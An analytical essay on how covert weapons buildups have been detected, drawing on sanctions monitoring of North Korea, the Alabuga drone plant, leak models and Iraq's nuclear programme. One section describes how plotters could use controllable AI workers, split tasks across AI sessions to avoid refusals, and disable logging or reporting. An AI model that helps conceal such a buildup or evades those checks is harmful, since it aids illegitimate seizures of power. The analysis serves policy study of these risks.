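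The findings came out seven months after the seizure, but Reuters, in a report carried by Astro Awani, found that the Malaysian firms had registered Glocom's website in 2009, so the business had been advertising for about eight years. The website closed after the Panel wrote to the front companies, but the business continued. NK News saw a draft of a later Panel report that recorded two deliveries of Glocom radios to Ethiopia's army in 2022.

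| Case | Violation or first known activity | Findings became public | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts in the 2012 rocket | Purchases in 2006 and 2010 | February 2015 | about 9 and 5 years |
| Parts in the 2016 rocket | Launch in February 2016 | February 2017 | 1 year, longer from purchase |
| Jie Shun | Sailed in July 2016 | February 2017 | 7 months |
| Glocom's shipment to Eritrea | July 2016 | February 2017 | 7 months |
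| Glocom as a business | Website registered in 2009 | February 2017 | about 8 years |
| Angara | Delivery in September 2023 | March 2024 | 6 months |
| Kharkiv missile | Strike in January 2024 | April 2024, by a leak | 4 months |

The short delays are counted from a shipment or a strike, and would be years long if counted from the first purchases or Glocom's first known activity. The Panel was better at explaining finds than at searching for new ones. In most of these cases someone else made the initial find, such as the Egyptian authorities who searched the Jie Shun.

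This would be a serious limitation against plotters who stored their drones until the day of a coup, because there would be no wreckage to examine before then.

### Russia's veto

Russia vetoed the renewal of the Panel's mandate on 28 March 2024, three weeks after the Panel published its final report. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*, 13 members voted for renewal and China abstained. The mandate expired on 30 April.

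Russia argued that the sanctions had hurt ordinary North Koreans without achieving disarmament or dialogue, and it wanted to put a one-year limit on them. It also accused the Panel of bias and of relying on newspaper headlines and poor photographs. The United States replied that Russia really objected to the Panel because it had reported Russia's own violations. South Korea's representative compared Russia's veto to "destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed".

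The timing makes the American explanation more convincing, although Russia's complaint about the sanctions' results was fair. Its complaint about evidence was weaker, because the Panel used news reports and images but also inspected weapons and obtained company records, and a Russian expert on the Panel could challenge its conclusions.

Russia later called the Kharkiv inspection "classic made-to-order material", noting that the three experts came from Britain, Japan and South Korea. Russia had a point about procedure, because the full Panel never approved the experts' report. But there was strong physical evidence that the missile was North Korean, and Conflict Armament Research had separately reached the same conclusion.

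### The replacement outside the UN

In October 2024 the United States, Japan, South Korea and eight other countries formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). According to 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring*, Russia and China had used their positions on the Panel and the sanctions committee to keep some violations by their own companies out of public reports, but they have no such power over the MSMT.

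The MSMT's first report, *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), put North Korea's 2024 deliveries to Russia at up to 9 million artillery and rocket rounds and at least 100 ballistic missiles. It also identified individual Russian aircraft that had carried missiles or related cargo in November and December 2023. The report came out about a year and a half after those flights, so the new arrangement isn't necessarily faster than the Panel.

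It is also harder to check, because the MSMT attributed most of its main findings to "an MSMT participating state" without naming the state or explaining how that state knew. For the ammunition, the MSMT also cited a lower estimate by the Open Source Centre, a research group, of 4.2 to 5.8 million rounds over a longer period. The two counts may not include the same munitions, but readers can't tell how much of the gap this explains.

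A second report, in October 2025, covered cybercrime and North Koreans who work remotely in information technology. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* praised the report's detail but found that it described many ways of moving money without showing how they fit together. That makes it hard for governments to decide which part of the network to disrupt.

The third report, MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), came out on 16 September. It estimated that 35,600 to 101,280 North Koreans were working abroad, some of them in the drone factories at Alabuga, and that overseas labour earned the government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. The MSMT warned 35 countries before publication and included the replies that contained new information.

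The Panel's replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), has less authority than a UN body. According to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2026), some Council members appear to share this view, and the team could improve its credibility by admitting more countries and explaining how it works. 38 North expected neutral governments to be inclined to ignore the team's requests, but multinational companies to heed them for fear of losing access to Western banks. It also noted that Russian and Chinese experts, though often obstructive, had made the Panel's agreed findings more persuasive. MSMT members may have their own reasons to go easy on a big trading partner like China.

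Hou (2026), in *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*, reports that the North Korean government called the MSMT's scrutiny of its economic ties unlawful interference. In October it added that the United States and its allies could not prove that their sanctions worked, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). The second objection is better, because even accurate reports of violations don't show that the sanctions achieved anything.

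### Exposure and prevention

The Panel published 20 reports between 2010 and 2024, according to the MSMT, but North Korea's weapons programmes continued. The country, which had tested its first nuclear device in 2006, launched roughly 150 ballistic missiles between 2019 and April 2025. By April 2026, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency put North Korea's arsenal at "a few dozen" warheads. The Panel's *Report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1874 (2009)* (2019) described the nuclear and missile programmes as "intact" and the latest sanctions as ineffective.

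Oil imports are the clearest example of violations that the Panel detected quickly but the Council never responded to effectively. The Council limited North Korea's imports of refined petroleum to 500,000 barrels a year from 2018, and the Panel found that the country broke the limit every year. In its final report, the Panel counted 87 tanker deliveries in about nine months of 2023. According to 38 North, 55 governments called for action, but Russia and China blocked it.

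Governments did act on some smaller matters. They barred ships on a UN blacklist from their ports, although North Korea adapted by giving ships false identities. Egypt destroyed the Jie Shun's weapons and shut down a company involved in the case. 38 North's reviewer, who had worked on sanctions, thought the Panel's reports had at least made life harder for violators. Russia was willing to accept the diplomatic damage of a veto, which suggests that the reports caused some discomfort.

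AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) reports a human rights group's finding that banned coal and mineral exports recovered once UN oversight ended in April 2024. The recovery does not by itself show how much the Panel had prevented, because North Korea had also gained a powerful partner in Russia, which would have made evasion easier even with the Panel in place. The two countries' large-scale arms trade began in 2023, while the Panel was still investigating.

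Without the Panel, North Korea would probably have built much the same arsenal, perhaps somewhat sooner and more cheaply. Intelligence agencies would still have known a good deal, and groups such as Conflict Armament Research would have published some of it. Banks, port officials and smaller governments would have had less information, and North Korea could have used each front company for longer. Nobody has a good estimate of how much difference these delays made.

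A report every six months can be useful against North Korea's decades-long weapons programme, because the country will need more parts next year. It would be far less useful against plotters who needed only a year to build 10,000 drones. If officials seized one of their shipments in the fifth month and investigators took seven months to publish, as the Panel did with the Jie Shun and the Glocom radios, the report would appear at the end of the year, when the plotters were finishing the last drone.

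## Leaked documents checked against images: Russia's Alabuga drone factory

Outsiders heard about the Shahed plant at Alabuga five months before it delivered a drone. Within another 15 months they had its floor plans, staffing tables and contract with Iran, and could check these against satellite images and wreckage. No other recent weapons plant has such a full public record, but nobody publicly identified the building until deliveries had begun.

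### The motorboat cover

Managers called the drone work "Project Boat". In their correspondence a drone was a "boat", its explosives were "bumpers", and Iran was "Ireland" or "Belarus", according to the Washington Post story that the Press Herald reprinted. A retired official of Russia's Federal Security Service ran security, and managers took the passports of highly skilled staff to stop them leaving the country.

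The cover story about boats also appeared in public. *Giant New Factory Giant New Scam* (2023), an article reposted on a blog, quotes a January 2023 press release saying that a company called Dolphin-Alabuga would start making boats in the zone that April, with output rising from 2,000 a year to 20,000 within 15 years. The product was false, but the April date was right, and 2,000 was close to the 2,400 drones a year in Alabuga's agreement with Iran. The boat company's representative, Alexey Florov, also ran Albatross, a drone maker in the same zone. Hacked files later listed the Shahed-136 as the "Dolphin 632 motorboat", according to Nordot.

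Albatross provided cover for recruitment. It made a small reconnaissance drone, the M5, which it advertised for civilian uses such as mapping farmland. Its workshop took up 2,500 of the 40,000 square metres in one of the Shahed halls. Faragasso and Albright found that recruiters emphasised the M5 and didn't mention the Shahed. Recruiters told other applicants only that the job was in "composites" and, when asked what that meant, listed industries including mining and medicine. The M5 was a better cover than the boats because it was actually being built at the site, where anyone who doubted it could have seen the work.

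### From the deal to the building

Builders started the two original halls in 2021 and had largely finished the exteriors by April 2022. Lorries delivered equipment that August. Bermudez and colleagues think this was probably the start of fitting out the halls for drones, but Faragasso and Albright date Alabuga's decision to make Shaheds to late 2022. The equipment may instead have been for the halls' original purpose, and the images don't show which.

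*Airborne Axis* (2025), a study by the American research group C4ADS, uses hacked documents to date the agreement. Engineers from Alabuga toured Iranian drone plants from 5 to 14 November 2022 and reached an initial deal while there. On 19 November the Washington Post reported a deal, citing US and other Western intelligence, so someone had probably been monitoring the negotiations. In February 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that an Iranian delegation had visited an "empty site" in Yelabuga where the plant was to be built.

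The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group led by the former UN weapons inspector David Albright, then looked for it. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2023), in *Is Iran Contributing to Russian Drone Manufacturing in Yelabuga?*, searched company records, job advertisements and Google Earth. They came close but found neither the building nor the firm responsible. They identified Albatross as a company of interest and suggested that Alabuga's management might be involved. They also cited two news reports with headlines about drones and boats, but didn't discuss the boats.

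Their overview image of the zone dated from April 2022, when both halls were nearly complete, so it probably showed the plant. They saw no significant security because the wall around the halls wasn't built until the summer of 2023. The phrase "empty site" may also have misled them, since the plant was set up in buildings that were already standing.

The US government supplied the location on 9 June 2023, when the White House released a satellite image of the site taken in April, according to PBS's *U.S. says Iran is helping Russia build an attack drone factory* (2023). In July two Russian outlets, Protokol and Razvorot, published details from internal documents, including an estimate that Alabuga had assembled about 70 drones in March, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Assembles Iranian Drones for Use Against Ukraine* (2023). The Washington Post published a much fuller account in August.

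| Date | What became public | Time since the November 2022 deal | Compared with first deliveries, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2022 | The deal | days | 5 months before |
| 5 February 2023 | The town | 3 months | 2 months before |
| 9 June 2023 | The building | 7 months | 2 months after |
| 17 August 2023 | Floor plans, staffing and schedule | 9 months | 4 months after |
| 4 February 2024 | Contract and payments | 15 months | 10 months after |
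| July 2025 | The assembly line, on Russian television | 32 months | 27 months after |
| March 2026 | A study of the whole complex from images | 40 months | 35 months after |

The detection lag was therefore about seven months for the building, or ten if the lorries of August 2022 mark the start. US officials may have detected the building sooner, since their image was two months old when they released it. By July 2023 Alabuga had received 600 complete drones from Iran and assembled about 300 more with its own airframes. Detection after seven months would have been early enough to stop a force of 10,000 if anyone had been in a position to act, but the United States and the European Union did not begin to sanction companies connected to the plant until December.

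### Matching the plans to the buildings

The Post's documents came from someone who worked on the project, opposed the invasion of Ukraine and hoped that publicity would bring sanctions and obstruct production. The files ran from winter 2022 to spring 2023 and included factory-floor blueprints, personnel records and presentations for the Defence Ministry. At the Post's request, the Institute's staff spent hundreds of hours assessing them, according to *Visible Progress at Russia's Shahed Drone Production Site* (Albright and Burkhard, 2023).

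The analysts had to establish which building each plan described. Alabuga numbers its halls in order of construction, and the two Shahed halls are 8.1 to the east and 8.2 to the west. The layouts assigned all of 8.2 but only part of 8.1 to the Shahed. The layout of 8.2 also showed the engine test cells whose snowy roof Albright and colleagues picked out in November 2023.

Satellite images are a better test of a leaked floor plan if the plan leaks before construction is finished, because a forger would have to guess what the builders were going to put up. The Jerusalem Post shared such a plan with the Institute earlier in 2023. In mid-September, a satellite photographed new construction at the plant that "directly" correlated with the plan, according to the Post.

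Staffing tables are harder to check against satellite images. One leaked presentation divided the project's engineers and managers into 34 teams with 242 people, 136 of them students, and placed them in buildings near the halls. Students and recruits were to make up more than 70 per cent of the day shift. Satellite images showed eight dormitories 350 metres from the halls, complete by April 2023, and later a covered walkway joining them to the plant. The walkway is good evidence that people living in the dormitories worked on drones, but it doesn't show that many of them were teenagers. The staffing tables listed the posts Alabuga wanted to fill, almost three-quarters of which were vacant in January 2023.

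The schedule had three stages, starting with reassembling Iranian drones and ending with making most of the drone at Alabuga. Analysts could compare this schedule with the drones downed in Ukraine. C4ADS examined parts from three series of them. The first, marked M, was almost identical to Iran's own model, the second had small internal changes, and the third differed most, as one would expect from the schedule.

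Albright and colleagues also compared the contract's planned deliveries with Ukrainian counts of drones launched. The figures matched from May to August 2023, but launches began to exceed planned deliveries in September. That fits the date Bermudez and colleagues gave for regular production, based on vehicles, crates and a finished security wall.

Building 13.1, a short distance away, is the best example of using both kinds of evidence. Albright and Faragasso (2024), in *Imagery Update*, knew from internal documents that Alabuga had commissioned it in April 2024 to make engines, which images alone would not have revealed. An image from August showed more than 200 cars outside, far more than in June, and they took this as a sign that work had started. But in the images they could see no foundry, which is needed to make the engine's metal parts and would give off a lot of heat and fumes. They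 suggested that another company was supplying the forged parts.

### What the leaks got wrong or left out

Genuine documents can mislead when people write them to impress their superiors. The Post's source said the first Iranian drones arrived before the plant was ready, and staff tried to reassemble them on a warehouse floor. Managers bought some tables and staged photographs of assembly work for the Defence Ministry. Senior officials spent a week taking and retaking the photographs. An outsider who found only these photographs would have thought the project was further along than it was.

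In February 2024, a group calling itself Prana Network released 10 gigabytes of hacked files from Sahara Thunder, a Tehran company that acted as a front for Iran's defence ministry. The files included 45 documents on the company's dealings with Alabuga. The contract price was 108.5 billion roubles, about $1.75 billion, for 6,000 drone kits, technology and equipment. The contract also included 300,000 hours of training in Iran and another 300,000 at Alabuga. The Moscow Times had earlier put the cost at 115 to 130 million roubles, presumably meaning billion.

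Another contract called for Alabuga to deliver about 2.07 tonnes of gold, and other payments went through a trading company in the United Arab Emirates. Satellite images and wreckage could not have revealed any of this. But C4ADS could not establish who was behind the hack and doesn't vouch for the files. It checked what it could, for example by comparing the dates of Russian visits to Iran with aircraft-tracking data.

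Both sets of documents end in 2023, and analysts have followed the plant's later growth mainly through images. In June 2025 the Telegram channel Dnipro OSINT found new building work across 1.39 square kilometres, most of it dormitories, according to Hubina (2025), in *OSINT Report*. The zone grew by 340 hectares in the year to May 2026, according to Ukrinform's *Alabuga Special Economic Zone, where Russia manufactures Shaheds, expands by 340 hectares* (2026). But analysts have no recent floor plans showing what the new buildings are for. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia expands Shahed drone plant in Tatarstan, satellite photos show* (2025) notes that the images did not show when the latest workshops would start production.

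### Forecasts of the plant's output

Most forecasts were too low, including Alabuga's own.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Contract: 148 drones a month in 2023 | About 256 a month from April to December |
| Contract: 226 a month in 2024 | About 444 a month from January to August |
| Contract: 6,000 drones by September 2025 | Reached by about the end of August 2024 |
| The Institute, August 2023: unlikely to reach 6,000 on time | Reached a year early |
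| White House, June 2023: could be fully operational in early 2024 | Regular production by about September 2023 |
| The Institute, September 2024: another 4,700 by September 2025 | 2,700 attack drones a month by that September |
| Internal plans, reported July 2023: full automation in two to three years | Still recruiting thousands of workers in late 2025 |

The Institute had good reasons for doubt in 2023, because the files showed a 37-day delay, unfilled jobs and no Russian engine. But they described the project at its most chaotic and couldn't show how much money and labour the state would later put into it. Albright also told the Post that Russia had a credible way to begin regular attacks with hundreds of drones within about a year, which proved correct.

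*Giant New Factory Giant New Scam* was further off. It argued that the plant was probably a scheme to extract government money, and that teenagers assembling drones by hand might make 200 a month at best. Its reasons for suspicion were that established arms makers had turned down the contract, and that promising 20,000 "boats" a year in 15 years sounded like a way to avoid ever being held to account. Alabuga passed that rate in under three years. The article also quotes US Defense Intelligence Agency analysts, whose forecast was much closer. They expected a stockpile "orders of magnitude larger" than anything seen until then. By September 2025 the plant was reportedly making more attack drones each month than Russia had launched in the war up to August 2023.

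The automation forecast was the one clear overestimate, because Russia found it easier to add workers than robots. Ukrainian intelligence reported in November 2025 that Alabuga planned to bring in about 12,000 North Koreans to work shifts of at least 12 hours for roughly $2.50 an hour.

Albright and colleagues' estimates of Alabuga's output, which are based on launch counts, may also be too high. They assume that every drone not supplied by Iran came from Alabuga, so they would be overestimates if a second Russian plant made some of them.

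### A quieter plant at Izhevsk

A second factory, in the city of Izhevsk, makes a Shahed copy called the Garpiya-A1, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Ramps Up Production of Shahed Drone Clones at New Izhevsk Facility*. Kupol, part of the state arms maker Almaz-Antey, bought the factory in 2019, reportedly to make equipment for nuclear power stations. Two researchers at the International Institute for Strategic Studies described the expansion there, but the link between the drone and the factory came from European intelligence sources who spoke to Reuters.

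In *Alabuga Drone Plant*, Seltzer and Caves (2024) reconstructed Alabuga's suppliers, owners and trade in detail but found only limited information about the Garpiya. The two drones are similar and Russia uses both in the same war, so the difference in available information probably has a lot to do with the plants. Kupol, which makes the Garpiya, already had a factory and a place in the arms industry, while Alabuga had a brochure for tenants and had to recruit thousands of new workers, many through social media. By July 2025 Alabuga's owners had stopped hiding the plant, and Albright told CNN that showing it off was a sign of confidence (RNZ, 2025).

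A builder planning a coup could be harder to detect than Kupol. If it used its own design, it would need no foreign partner, and at Alabuga both the first news and the hacked contract came out through the deal with Iran. Analysts would have no launches to count before the coup, so they would have to estimate output from building sizes or, with luck, a leaked plan. Even a leaked plan could be wrong, since Alabuga's plan for 2024 was too low by about half.

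Any large project still needs drawings, schedules and staff lists, which an employee or a hacker can copy. A builder with capable robots would have fewer employees to copy them, but probably no fewer files. Without a leak, finding the site would be much harder. In February 2023, Albright's team knew the town and had identified a company that shared a building with the Shahed line, but still couldn't locate the plant.

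## How long people keep a secret, and what automation would change

Thousands of people have kept some very large secrets for years, and the leaks that did occur often changed nothing. Automation may therefore protect a covert buildup less than many people would expect. They assume that a secret is more likely to leak when more people know it, which would make a buildup with fewer workers much safer for its makers. Leaks like this do happen, and a single employee who opposed the invasion of Ukraine got Alabuga's floor plans into a newspaper.

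### Grimes's model

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, put numbers on this idea to test popular conspiracy theories, such as a faked Moon landing. The model assumes that everyone who knows a secret has the same small chance, p, of exposing it in a given year, on purpose or by accident, and that one leak is enough. If N people know, the chance of at least one leak in a year is φ, and the chance of exposure by year t is L:

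φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

L = 1 − exp(−t × φ)

Grimes estimated p from three American scandals that insiders exposed. One was PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the National Security Agency (NSA), which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 after about six years. The others were the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men's syphilis untreated, and unsound forensic work at the FBI. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and set N to the number of staff in the whole organisation. PRISM, with 30,000 people over six years, gives the lowest p, about 4 in a million. The FBI case gives about 245 in a million, 60 times as high. Grimes used the lowest figure to be generous to the conspirators.

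| People who know | 1 year, p = 4 in a million | 10 years, p = 4 in a million | 1 year, p = 245 in a million | 10 years, p = 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 2% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 4% | 20% | 89% |
| 27,000 | 10% | 65% | 63% | over 99.9% |

Grimes concluded that secrets shared by thousands of people tend to come out within decades, but a covert buildup may need only a year. Using the lower estimate of each person's yearly chance of exposing the secret, his model implies that 1,257 people could keep it for ten years, or nearly 13,000 for one year, with no more than a 5 per cent risk of exposure. Making 10,000 drones in a year at Alabuga's planned staffing would take about 4,300 people. Their chance of exposure would be 1.7 per cent at the lower estimate and 48 per cent at the higher. The model therefore gives little reason to expect that the secret would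 come out in time, although it is often cited as proof that big secrets do come out.

The formula also wrongly treats φ, a probability that can't exceed 1, as a rate, so the risk in the first year can never pass 63 per cent, however many people know. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) calculates the risk by week instead, and finds that a secret shared by 2.1 million telecoms workers would have a 95 per cent chance of coming out within 20 weeks, compared with three years under the yearly version. For 27,000 people at the lower p, switching from years to weeks changes the ten-year figure by only about two percentage points.

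### Problems with estimating p

Secrets that nobody has exposed can't appear in the sample, which probably makes p too high. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) makes this objection and also disputes the headcounts. The 30,000 people in the PRISM estimate are the NSA's entire staff, few of whom would have known about the programme. If only 300 knew, p would be about 100 times as high. The two errors bias p in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

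Hagen also points out that the Tuskegee study lasted 40 years. Grimes counted only the last 25 because he judged that the study became unethical once penicillin was available. Hagen's objection to that judgment is fair. Hagen also treats the longer duration as proof that Grimes's argument fails, but counting all 40 years only lowers the Tuskegee estimate of p from 4.2 to 2.6 in a million.

A more damaging criticism is that a leak often fails to expose the secret. In 2006, Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, said the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised the alarm. Hagen notes that their warnings had little effect until Snowden produced documents.

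The model also assumes that each person's silence is independent of everyone else's and of their own past behaviour. Ross, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, thinks this is wrong, because someone who has kept quiet for years will probably go on doing so, and senior conspirators can threaten junior ones. Ross also doubts that anyone can estimate p for unexposed secrets. The absolute numbers in the table are therefore of little use, but a secret is still probably safer when fewer people know it and it has to be kept for less time.

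People who do speak out often take a while to reach someone who can help. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that whistleblowers tended to turn to more independent, outside bodies over time. If an employee first complained to a manager, several months of a one-year buildup could easily pass before an outside body heard about it. At least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers studied acted for apparently moral reasons, and only 13 per cent reported anonymously. Four of the 30 received death threats, three of whom worked for private companies. The cases came from public lists of notable whistleblowers, so people who gave up early are probably missing.

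### The Manhattan Project

The American programme that built the first atomic bombs involved about 130,000 people, or perhaps half a million counting turnover. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, most of them did not know what they were making. Even so, FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* reports more than 1,500 leak investigations. If 130,000 people worked on the project for three years, that is roughly 4 investigations per 1,000 people per year, almost a thousand times Grimes's lower p.

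Hardly any of these leaks mattered. The most serious press leak came in March 1944, when John Raper described the secret town of Los Alamos in the Cleveland Press, but the public did not learn of the bomb until after Hiroshima, 17 months later. In Washington, the army's work on an atomic weapon was "something of an 'open secret'", according to History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project*. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war production, asked about the project's plants in 1943 but dropped the inquiry at the secretary of war's request.

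The Soviet government knew far more than the American public did. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave it a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) notes that the project's security forces listened to telephone calls and read mail but caught no spy at Los Alamos. An internal history from 1944, quoted in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014), wrongly concluded that prompt action had kept any substantial amount of information from foreign spies.

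The project therefore leaked extensively to a foreign power but very little to the voters and legislators who were paying for it. If a coup plot leaked in the same way, a rival state might know all about the plotters' drones and keep quiet, either to protect its source or because it would benefit from the coup.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, an outwardly civilian organisation that developed such weapons. It employed roughly 30,000 people. Western governments had suspicions, especially after anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Western governments did not understand Biopreparat's role or scale until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected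 to Britain during a trip to France.

At Grimes's lower value of p, a secret shared by 30,000 people would have had an 82 per cent chance of exposure within those 15 years, so Biopreparat kept its secret somewhat better than the model predicts. The police state helped, because few of the staff could travel abroad and no Soviet newspaper would have printed their story. A private company in a democracy could not rely on either restriction.

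Pasechnik's information also went to governments first. Britain and the United States pressed Moscow in private, and the public learned little until Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

Fuchs and Pasechnik were unusual because each understood what the work was for and could reach an outsider able to judge the information. Most of their colleagues lacked that understanding, that access, or both. The number of employees is therefore a poor guide to the risk of a leak, and a builder who automated thousands of routine jobs might remove hardly anyone like Fuchs.

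### The argument that AI removes the witnesses

Forethought argues that a secret build-out is possible partly because AI would replace workers who might blow the whistle. At the higher p, cutting the 4,300 people in the earlier example to 43 would lower the chance of exposure over a year from 48 per cent to about 1 per cent.

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* adds that AI workers are easier to control than the people they replace. They can't leave the building, and their owner can read everything they write, interrogate them and erase their memories. The essay compares this with a secret military project in North Korea, where such measures are costly and make people less productive. A company could also use AI to monitor its remaining employees' computers and keep likely whistleblowers off sensitive work. One reviewer of the essay doubted that AI companies would reorganise themselves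 so quickly or with so little regard for their staff. That doubt is reasonable for a company acting openly, but less so for one whose leaders are already planning a coup.

Automation has advanced furthest in design, at least for software. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, note that Google recently used AI to write more than a quarter of its new code, and AI now does much more of such work. They expect the most capable systems to appear first inside the companies that build them, where outsiders can't see how they are used, and warn that this could let power accumulate undetected. A small group could probably develop a drone's guidance software with very few engineers. It would still need people, or good robots, to build prototypes, fly them outdoors and recover the wreckage. But the argument that automation helps keep a secret is strongest for design, because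 designers are the employees most likely to know what a weapon is for.

Automation of factory work is much further behind. Both Alabuga and Fire Point still relied on human workers in 2026, although Alabuga had planned to be fully automated by then. This doesn't prove that a plant without workers is impossible, since workers may just be cheaper than robots, but nobody has publicly shown such a plant making drones at this scale.

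Building a new hall or refitting an old one still takes crews. Automating that work would matter less for secrecy, because builders can put up an ordinary hall without knowing what will go inside, as they did at Alabuga in 2021. With an earth-covered explosives store, however, they could tell what it was for.

Plotters could automate their own purchasing fairly easily, since ordering parts is office work, but they could not replace their suppliers' staff, who might report a suspicious order. Two outside companies, a British forge and an American furnace maker, warned officials about Iraqi orders.

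Command needs the fewest people but may matter most. A Shahed drone needs no pilot, but crews still have to prepare and launch it. Those crews would realise what the force was for when they saw that the targets were in their own capital, and some might refuse. If AI systems replaced them, the plotters would no longer need anyone else's consent to launch an attack.

### The people who remain

Even a fully automated plant would have outsiders around it. Electricians would connect it to the grid, lorry drivers would visit, neighbours would hear test flights, and auditors would check the accounts. Like most Manhattan Project workers, they would each see part of the project without being told the rest. Former employees would know more, particularly if they had helped set up the production line. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests moving replaced staff to other teams, so that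 a sudden wave of departures doesn't attract attention.

Automation would also make it easier to identify a whistleblower among the few insiders left. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) proposes a reporting system that would let an employee credibly deny having sent a report, while still helping auditors decide where to look. The system should work better in a large organisation. If only five people knew about the drones, their employer could suspect all five as soon as an auditor arrived.

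Plans to police AI also depend on insiders. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracking computer chips through supply chains, power use and inspections, but checking for banned research partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Automating the researchers would weaken that check, and because research leaves fewer physical traces than chips do, inspectors would have less other evidence to rely on.

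### Logs, refusals and faster searches

AI workers could create new ways for the secret to come out. The records an owner keeps to monitor them could also describe the whole project, from the first design to the last order for explosives. A single technician who copied those files would have the kind of broad documentary evidence that Snowden had and Klein lacked. The owner could delete the records or turn logging off, but that would make it harder for engineers to find faults.

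The AI might also refuse to help. Forethought recommends that companies train AI systems to follow the law, log how the systems are used, and review the logs for signs of a plot. It acknowledges that misuse may be hard to recognise in a single session, because much of the work would look legitimate. Plotters could divide the job so that one copy of the system designs an airframe and another orders batteries, much as the Manhattan Project divided its workers. A chief executive might demand a version with few safeguards. Refusals are therefore a better defence against an outsider or a junior employee than against the head of the company that trained the system.

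An AI system that reported suspicious requests to the authorities would be more dangerous to plotters than one that only refused to help. But companies have many lawful reasons to design drones, so even a low rate of false reports could make the real one hard to find. The plotters could also disconnect the system from the internet so that it couldn't send reports.

Investigators could use AI too. In 1988, British officials failed to connect the two English forges' enquiries about tubes for Iraq's supergun. Software that read both enquiries might have connected them, but it could not have found Walter Somers's warning, which officials never wrote down. A tax authority could compare millions of invoices in a similar way, but it would need legal access to them and people to follow up the matches.

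## What inspectors and disclosures later revealed: Iraq, Libya and Syria

When a country loses a war, changes its government or strikes a bargain, inspectors can sometimes enter its buildings, read its files and question its engineers. Their findings are the strongest evidence about detection because they show what was really there, whereas outsiders can usually check their estimates only against one another's. Outsiders can miss a real programme or raise a false alarm about one that doesn't exist. US intelligence made both mistakes about Iraq within 12 years, and the first probably contributed to the second. The best-kept secrets are probably absent from these cases, as with the scandals Grimes studied.

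### Iraq's magnets

In 1981 Iraq decided to enrich uranium with electromagnets. By 1991 its nuclear weapons programme may have cost $5 billion to $10 billion and employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, according to *Iraq’s Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992). Even at Grimes's lower leak rate, a secret shared by that many people is more likely than not to come out within ten years. Outsiders suspected that Iraq wanted a bomb but didn't know it was using electromagnets. Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for a bomb.

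Electromagnetic separation sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The lighter atoms, which bombs need, follow a slightly tighter curve than the heavier ones, so the two kinds land in different places. In the simplest design, the distance between them is:

gap = beam radius × (difference in mass ÷ average mass)

A calutron with a beam radius of 100 centimetres separates uranium-235 from uranium-238 by about 1.3 centimetres. That leaves enough room for two collecting pockets, but each machine can process only a tiny amount of uranium. In *Iraq's calutrons*, Gsponer and Hurni (1995) calculate that making 50 kilograms of uranium-235 a year would take at least 1,000 machines, plus about 300 more to finish the enrichment.

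The United States had used magnets to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, then turned to more efficient methods. It published most of the details in the following decade, when people believed no country would enrich uranium for weapons this way again. Iraq chose the method partly because the designs were public and the main equipment was not on nuclear export control lists.

Iraq's engineers also avoided large orders that might worry a supplier's government, according to *EMIS Procurement*, from Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks. Tarmiya, the first production plant, needed almost 1,500 high-voltage power supplies. Iraq bought about 40 from seven companies, took several apart and built copies from cheap, easily available parts. It also bought graphite one grade below the kind that needed an export permit.

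Some purchases were harder to disguise. Iraqi officials worried about their orders for hollow copper conductors, which were very specialised, but the Finnish supplier apparently never asked what they were for. An American company sold Iraq six power supplies, supposedly for radio-frequency equipment and testing, but five had the unusually stable voltage that uranium separation requires. A large European foundry made six iron pieces for an Iraqi state company and, at about the same time, received an order from another European company for 28 pieces, six of them identical to Iraq's. The foundry could have suspected from the matching orders that Iraq was buying through an intermediary, although large iron castings have many uses.

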